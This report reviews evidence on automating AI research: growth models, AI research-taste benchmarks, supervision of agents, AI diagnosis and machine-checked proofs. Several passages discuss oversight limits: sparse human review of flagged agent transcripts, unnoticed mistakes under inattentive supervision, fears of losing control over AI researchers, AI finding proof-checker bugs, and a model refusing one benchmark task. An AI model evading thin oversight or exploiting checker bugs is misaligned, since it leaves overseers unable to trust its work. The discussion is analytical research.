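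The loops can accelerate progress together even when neither would do so alone. In the example above, software research slows down with β at 1.25 and m at 1. If each doubling of software efficiency also brings in enough money to buy chips that raise research effort by another 0.3 doublings, m becomes 1.3 and progress accelerates. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of research tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

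In the simulation, software research is fully automated, so AI has to choose the experiments. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Human direction must therefore make up a shrinking share of the work. If people kept a fixed tenth of software research and σ was below 1, the software loop would stop accelerating.

Others are less certain that the loops are strong enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the same researchers, gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The corresponding chances are about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might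 not be enough to produce one, whereas automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

### Research tasks that people keep

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. (He is not the Charles Jones who works with Tonetti.) Three things determine how much AI speeds up the laboratory's progress: the share of research tasks AI can do, how good AI is at them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. One of his examples of a task is defining the research question, so the model treats choosing a direction as a task like collecting data.

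Suppose machines become infinitely productive at every task they do. In the United States, about two thirds of research spending goes to labor. If people keep a share ρ of the tasks they do today, progress can speed up by at most

(1/(ρ × 2/3))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of today's human research tasks that people keep | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
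| 75% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 10% | 48 times | 225 times | about 3,400 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With σ at 0.5, that requires AI to take over a little more than half of what human researchers do, however productive it is at those tasks. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it has to be. If AI does 60% of the human tasks, machines have to become about a hundred times as productive, but at 80%, ten times is enough.

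If direction were the only work left to people and made up a tenth of their present tasks, research could still go up to 225 times as fast. Research could therefore speed up enormously even if only people ever directed it. But the figure depends on the laboratory putting the money it saves into the remaining human tasks. Extra money may speed up growing cells, but ten people don't choose the next experiment ten times as fast as one. If the amount of human direction can't increase at all, the maximum speedup falls to 15 times.

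The evidence for a σ of about 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated σ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below 1 in all of them. But the study compared teams with different people in them, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Benjamin Jones also points out that economics has advanced far more slowly than computers have sped up matrix inversion. This is good evidence that speeding up one research task achieves little, but weaker evidence about an AI that does most research tasks. His own formula allows such an AI to be transformative.

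His model leaves out the loop in which AI improves AI and describes only the first effect of a jump in AI's abilities. If ideas become harder to find, that effect fades. Raising economic growth tenfold also requires progress in many fields at once, because slow fields hold back the economy much as slow tasks hold back a laboratory. Even a much smaller acceleration would matter a great deal. Raising annual growth from 1.8% to 2.6% for 150 years would make people about 50 times as rich as they are today.

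Checking can be another weak link. Benjamin Jones expects that when a single mistake ruins the result, as in rocket design, laboratories will add verification tasks and divide them between people and AI. He thinks AI that can verify its own work may be critical for reducing the cost of human checks.

### When people choose and AI does everything else

Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science, gives the total speed-up of a process whose steps happen in sequence. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: people spend 10 choosing the experiments and 60 writing code and analyzing results, and the experiments run for 30. If AI makes everything except the choosing a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 10.9 days, about a ninth as long. Choosing the experiments, which people still do, then takes up 92% of the project's time.

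The table adds the possibility that the company has no spare chips, so the experiments still run for 30 days.

| Who chooses the experiments | Experiments run a hundred times as fast | Experiments run at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI, a hundred times as fast as people | 100 times | 3.3 times |
| AI, which also needs only half as many experiments | 200 times | 6.5 times |

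Automating the choice speeds up research far more when computing power is plentiful. An AI that chose no faster or better than a person would bring no speed-up in either column, though it might reduce labor costs.

People can choose the next set of experiments while the current set runs, so the slowest step determines the company's speed. If running takes 30 days and choosing takes 10, a company where people choose is as fast as one where AI chooses. The AI helps only if it chooses better, so that the company learns more from each day on the chips. A shortage of computing power can therefore make bad choices very harmful, even when having people choose adds no delay.

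### Research taste as a skill that AI acquires

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models choosing better rather than choosing faster. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), research effort is

R = research taste × experiment throughput

where throughput depends on coding work and on the compute available for experiments. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand about 3.7, which means that the best researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much. Choosing takes no time in this equation. Human directors therefore put no ceiling on research, but they keep one of its two factors at a human level.

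The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point the project calls it a superhuman AI researcher. During this stage, AI gradually takes over choosing what to research, replacing the researchers with the worst taste first, until the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI continues to improve itself.

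The AI Futures Project tests whether taste alone could sustain acceleration by comparing how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable with how fast ideas become harder to find. This amounts to asking whether m exceeds β when taste is the only part of R that grows. The answer depends on how much better the best researchers are than the median, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how much research each further gain in software efficiency requires. With the project's median estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of its simulations the doublings get shorter. Even when doublings don't get shorter, progress can continue for years because companies keep adding compute.

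The assumptions about taste could easily be wrong. An AI three times as far above the median as the best human researcher would have a taste of 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51, and nobody has seen what such taste could achieve. The model also uses the average taste of a company's researchers, but a few of the best may already set the direction for everyone else. If so, an AI that only matches them would improve the company's choices less than the model implies.

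METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, treats coding and taste as a single skill in its forecast *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR also criticizes the larger model's dependence on one parameter, which sets whether each increase in the length of coding tasks AI can complete is easier to achieve than the last. Changing this parameter can move the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project later accepted much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

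### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's timelines became much shorter during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

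Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation means AI alone makes progress between about 1.2 and 2.4 times as fast.

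Lifland and colleagues use several methods to turn this into a date. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending what staff report about AI's effect on their productivity gives mid-2028. When they keep only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, their full model gives February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on data about the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

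The estimate also measures the pace of progress, not who directs it. In the 100-day project, progress would be 1.7 times as fast if AI made coding and analysis about 3.2 times as fast, even if people chose every experiment and the chips ran at their old speed. When Lifland and colleagues fit their model to the estimate, they infer that AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That inference comes from the model's equations, and a different model could explain the same acceleration with faster coding.

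Research taste, however good, is only part of directing research. An AI could choose the best experiments for making a model more capable while people decide whether the company should build a more capable model at all. Lifland and colleagues fear that people could lose control of that decision. They call for a pause or a substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend.

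### How far computing power limits progress

Even if AI writes all the code and chooses all the experiments, running those experiments still requires chips. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* treats the pace of software progress as a product of AI's cognitive work and compute. Like the essay, the table gives the two inputs equal weight and keeps compute fixed.

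| σ between cognitive work and compute | Pace with a hundred times as much cognitive work | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |

The essay's illustration uses a σ of 0.83. With a σ of 0.5, automating the last human task in AI research would barely matter, because the chips would already limit progress to about twice its old pace.

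Nobody has a reliable estimate of this σ. The best-known evidence comes from manufacturing plants, which may be a poor guide to AI companies. Economists can instead examine how AI companies divide their spending between researchers and chips when researchers become relatively more expensive, but the result depends on what counts as an experiment. A company whose models and stock of chips both grow tenfold can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are informative enough, but no more than before if useful experiments have to be as large as the newest models.

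The assumption of equal weights is also open to challenge. If a company had all of today's chips but only one researcher, the formula with σ at 0.71 would imply that adding any number of brilliant colleagues could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast, which is absurd. Such a company would be so short of labor that labor should have nearly all the weight. Real companies may also be short of labor, since their compute has grown much faster than their staff. If so, the true ceiling is higher than the table shows.

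Even if this objection is right, research is still delayed when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. A thousand more AI researchers can't shorten a month-long training run, though they might find a smaller test that answers the same question. The AI Futures Project expects companies with plentiful AI labor to move toward research that needs less compute. It also expects better coding to matter less and less as experiments run short of chips, so that further acceleration comes mainly from better research taste. Building more chips would ease the shortage directly, but it usually takes much longer than improving software.

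Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds that the most likely limit on chip research, robotics and biomedicine is the number of experiments scientists can run. Benjamin Jones likewise expects superintelligence to accelerate pure mathematics and software enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

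If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years must be spent on trials in patients, making every other step instantaneous would get each drug to patients only 1.7 times as fast. AI could still increase the number of drugs that succeed by choosing better candidates. If it raised the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, although each would still take six years to test.

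## Choosing what to work on: tests of AI against people

The forecasts of runaway research depend on AI choosing well what to try next, and in 2026 several groups measured how well it does. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) compares the larger choice, finding a problem worth solving, to picking a mountain, and the smaller ones, designing experiments and interpreting the results, to picking a route up it. In at least one careful test, AI now picks routes better than human experts do. There is much less evidence on how well it picks mountains, because in nearly every study people had chosen the problem before the AI started.

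### Eight research tasks and 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participant, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The participant reads the report and decides what to try next, until they have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Because everyone uses the same coding agent, being a better programmer gives no advantage.

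The eight tasks are secret to keep solutions out of future models' training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the participant selects 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts new text, and each language counts equally. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the participant has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages. The participant also has to decide whether removing cookie notices is worth an experiment.

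These are research decisions, but the task setters had already made the larger ones. They had decided that a small model in nine languages was worth training, which text it could learn from, how to measure success and how much to spend.

The human baseline for each task is the best attempt among the two or more experts who tried it. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across seven tasks and refused an eighth. Results varied widely between tasks, so the average is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

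The experts were a demanding baseline. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant research before they began. But they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test doesn't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do better than Opus 5.5 alone. That comparison matters more for wages, because a firm has reason to keep paying a human director who improves on the AI's choices. Still, the replacement test is no longer hypothetical for this part of direction, since compute can do it at about a thirtieth of the cost.

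Models' speed at reaching a good solution has improved much faster than their ability to find a better one. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months. They are also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement is real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varies between identical runs, and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

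None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so this result doesn't show a human advantage. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% changed a known method in some structural way. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

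In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data for measuring progress on four tasks, so the model had to work out for itself what would count as success. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 2.3 to about 1.1, roughly level with an expert who could see the score. The experts never tried the harder version, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a good part of the AI's performance depended on a clear measure of success, which people had supplied.

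AI may improve more slowly at picking problems than at picking experiments, and forecasts are sensitive to this difference. If both skills improved at TasteVal's recent pace, better research taste alone would sustain accelerating progress in 88% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, compared with 51% under the settings Kokotajlo chose in August.

### Research that people hand over

AI companies also record how agents do on their researchers' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without anyone stepping in during October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time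 at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If a quarter of their tasks are easy, they complete 22.5% overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to three quarters, the agents complete 47.5%. This kind of selection could therefore produce the whole rise. It could also hide progress, if researchers gave better agents harder work.

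Either way, a researcher chose each of these tasks, so the 46% measures how often an agent can carry out someone else's decision. In a report from September, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months had needed at least one intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. The small share of planning is weak evidence about who decides, because decisions take few words, and an agent could choose a month's research in one paragraph and then write a hundred thousand lines of code.

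Interviews are a better guide to where the ideas came from. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

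Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test of this kind of choice. It used 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, set off in an unhelpful direction. Claude models were given the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

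Anthropic selected moments when the person had chosen badly, so 64% doesn't mean the model has better judgment than its researchers. A second researcher might also have beaten the first most of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, but it also depends on the judgment of the Claude model that graded them.

### AI directing other agents

TasteVal is also a small trial of AI as a manager, since each model gave instructions to a coding agent and acted on its reports. To test whether this arrangement held the models back, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 when it directed a second copy of itself, too small a difference to matter. Directing a copy cost $190 per attempt, compared with $101 for working alone.

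So the AI could manage another agent without any loss, but with no measurable gain. This matters for economic models that treat direction and execution as separate inputs. The separation is natural when people direct and machines execute. But if one agent does both equally well, a firm that uses it may have no separate job of directing for a human or an AI to fill.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a larger project, to find out whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matches the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matches the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings and reached 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,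 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The agents also had far more time. If each researcher worked 40 hours and cost as much per hour as TasteVal's experts, their week cost about $9,500, roughly half as much as the agents. We can't tell from this comparison how far the two people would have got with ten times as many hours, but it does show that agents can organize a research project among themselves when they have a clear score to raise. A business manager rarely has such a score, since raising this month's profit by cutting product quality may ruin next year's.

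### Who chose the problems in mathematics

AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but people chose the problems. OpenAI's October release contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

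A mathematician can seriously attempt only a limited number of hard problems in a career, so much of the skill is choosing one that is both important and within reach. Judging which problems are within reach matters much less for a model that can attempt 4,000, because it can try them all. Farach similarly argued that managers' judgment matters less where a firm can cheaply try the alternatives. However, trying every problem doesn't reveal which ones are important. Whoever compiled the list of 4,000 relied on mathematicians' earlier decisions about which questions were worth asking.

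When trials are expensive, AI can make choosing which ones to run more important. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist may have the staff and money to run only three of the hundred plausible experiments an AI suggests.

The work was divided more evenly in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026, and a computer has checked the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A person therefore chose at least the initial approach, but we can't tell from Alpöge's account whether Claude would have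 found the proof without that guidance.

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture was more than 160 years old. His achievement was to see that it was worth stating, although he could not prove it. Neither the October release nor the November proof tests whether an AI can pose a question that mathematicians will still care about a century later.

### Choosing between projects

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to this with its TASTE benchmark, in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A pick counts as correct if it matches the preference of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, scored 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from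 guessing.

On this evidence, AI is worse than experts at choosing projects, but the experts' judgments are not a very reliable standard. When researchers first scored the proposals, other researchers agreed with them 53% of the time. Agreement rose after the raters discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the confident ones. A model might disagree with the experts because it has poor judgment or because it noticed something they missed. To find out which, someone would have to carry out both projects and compare the results, which is much more expensive than asking for opinions.

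*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise describes leading agents as performing poorly at open-ended research, and treats this as an unsolved bottleneck. It leaves open whether AI needs this skill to improve itself. Anthropic suspects that AI may not need much of it. The company argues that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

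Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, Anthropic expects research to keep accelerating, because setting direction is less than a tenth of the work. If AI does the rest, people can spend most of their time on direction, and each can direct far more projects. This is plausible as long as the twentieth project is nearly as good as the first. A researcher who has only three good ideas a year gains much less from being able to direct 20 projects.

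### How often people step in

People who work with agents leave a record of when they instruct, correct or stop them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more expertise.

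Scientists also use AI to help choose what to work on. According to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, the scientists supplied a specific question in about 35% of their messages to ChatGPT about research ideas, in 36% they asked it to improve an idea they already had, and in 23% they asked it to propose research questions. A scientist can reject every question ChatGPT proposes, so asking for proposals does not in itself hand over the decision.

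AI companies now give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, and that Claude models made the ratings. Outsiders can verify little of this. When METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

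People who supervise agents at this scale have little time for each piece of work. In October, an average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them.

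It is tempting to conclude from a low rate of intervention that agents hardly need direction any more. But the rate depends on how closely people look as well as on how often agents go wrong. Suppose a person steps in whenever they see a mistake. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tasks where the agent makes a mistake | Tasks the person looks at | Tasks where the person steps in | Tasks with an unnoticed mistake |
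|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | None |
| 20% | Half | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | A quarter | 10% | 30% |

A log of interventions would look the same in all three cases, even though the person has good reason to trust the agent in the first and is mostly not paying attention in the last. A company could tell the cases apart by having experts examine a random sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened.

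Inattention can even make agents look more successful. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. If engineers grew tired of correcting Claude and accepted mediocre work, some of those sessions might count as successes. Anthropic's staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, but Claude has also improved, so the records alone can't separate the effect of inattention from that of improvement.

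An agent that nobody interrupts may still need a person to choose its task. One of Anthropic's engineers asked Claude, with little explanation, to investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. But the engineer had chosen the problem. To learn whether agents need such instructions, a company would have to let some of them choose their own problems and compare the results.

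Frequent intervention doesn't prove that agents need direction, either. People sometimes interrupt out of habit, and sometimes they make things worse, as in the 129 cases where Anthropic's researchers steered a session off course.

### Long horizons and disputed goals

TasteVal's participants usually learn their score within ten minutes and finish within five days, whereas a company that decides what to research for the next five years gets one result, very late. Nobody sees what a different choice would have produced, and this obstacle, which Goldfarb and Fradkin discussed, affects both people and AI. The lack of evidence that AI can set a five-year research program therefore doesn't show that people do it well.

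The tests also take the final goal as given, whether it is a lower error in nine languages or a proof of a known conjecture. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Better forecasts from an AI would help with the release decision, for example by estimating how many people a new model would help and how likely criminals would be to misuse it. But the company, its users and the government could accept these estimates and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they weigh the benefits and dangers differently.

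Disagreement of this kind is hard to include in a test. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports interviews with 17 scientists, who wanted to keep control of different things, and EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) notes that no single boundary emerged. A test needs an answer key, either a measured result or a judgment that experts share. Anthropic looked for proposals on which researchers agreed, which gave TASTE usable answers by removing the most disputed choices.

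## Checking the work: what human and machine reviewers catch

Checking is easier to test than the choice of goals, because researchers can often learn the correct answer later and count the mistakes each reviewer caught. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep doing this work because AI reviewers will share the blind spots of the AI they review. Experiments have tested whether a person improves on what AI does alone and whether a machine can find an AI's mistakes, and the results vary greatly by type of work.

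### When a human reviewer helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better still, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse.

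Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes but also overrules a tenth of its right answers. (The numbers are invented.)

| AI's right answers, without a reviewer | Gain from corrected mistakes | Loss from overruled right answers | Right answers with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 points | 7 points | 78% |
| 90% | 5 points | 9 points | 86% |
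| 99% | 0.5 points | 9.9 points | 89.6% |

This reviewer improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. All the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed are more than two years old, and AI has become much more accurate since. A person who improved an older system's results could make a newer one's worse by intervening just as often. But firms also care how much damage each mistake does. Even if the AI were right 99% of the time, the reviewer would be worth having if each of the AI's mistakes did more than about 20 times as much damage as each of the reviewer's.

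### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

In Sweden's national breast cancer screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to a process in which AI first estimated the risk of cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the exams with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, in both cases with help from the AI.

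Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and required 44% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The workload fell almost entirely because fewer radiologists read each exam. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the AI sent about 90% of exams to a single radiologist. An exam therefore took about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2.

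Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

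MASAI compared people using AI with people alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because it also tested AI alone. One radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone detected 2% fewer. The trial classed both as no worse than two radiologists. The radiologist therefore seems to have added about 6% to what the AI found, though with a wide margin of error. But people were still involved even with "AI alone", because exams that the AI flagged went to a conference for a decision.

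If every exam still needs at least one radiologist, the supply of radiologists will continue to limit screening, but the same radiologists can screen about 1.8 times as many women as with double reading. If the AI also cleared the safest half of all exams without any reader, an exam would take 0.6 readings on average, and the same radiologists could screen over three times as many women as with double reading. A hospital can therefore raise the limit considerably without removing radiologists entirely.

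### Diagnosis without a doctor

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a system that works through a medical case on its own, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, then test and debate them before the system settles on one, so AI also does the checking.

The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These results are much better than Acemoglu expected of AI in hard tasks such as diagnosing a persistent cough. However, each test case had a known answer, while the cause of a persistent cough may never be confirmed.

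The comparison favors the AI because the physicians were generalists. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays this criticism from the news site TechCrunch, which said real hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would have happened to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital to test the system on real cases.

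The reported comparisons also don't show whether a doctor who reviewed the AI's diagnoses would have improved them. The AI's 83% accuracy is almost exactly the level at which the hypothetical reviewer above stops helping. A generalist who diagnoses only 36% of these cases correctly would probably correct fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, so their review could easily do harm. A specialist might do much better.

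### A checker that can't share the AI's mistakes

Doctors may never discover that a diagnosis was wrong. But when an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can immediately check that every step applies a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier result.

For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, an AI can write the first as 2m and the second as 2n, add them, and rewrite the sum as 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the AI wrote the sum as 2mn instead, the kernel would reject the proof, however confident the AI was and however many other AI systems agreed. Because the kernel only follows fixed rules, there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the AI.

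People used to write formal proofs by hand, which took too much work for most purposes. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic produced 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

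A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. Even so, mathematicians now run large proofs through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to exist in all of them. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false statement.

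The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed how well machine checking works. The proof is 17 million lines long, and a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct one day after its release. Sutherland, who ran the checks with the help of Claude, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes.

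### Whether it is the right theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts that version as well formed, even though it lacks the condition that the numbers be positive.

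Experts had already carefully examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. Two programs then confirmed that the new proof established exactly that statement. So people had to check the statement and the definitions behind it, while programs checked 17 million lines.

The part that people have to check isn't always so small. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI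 never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

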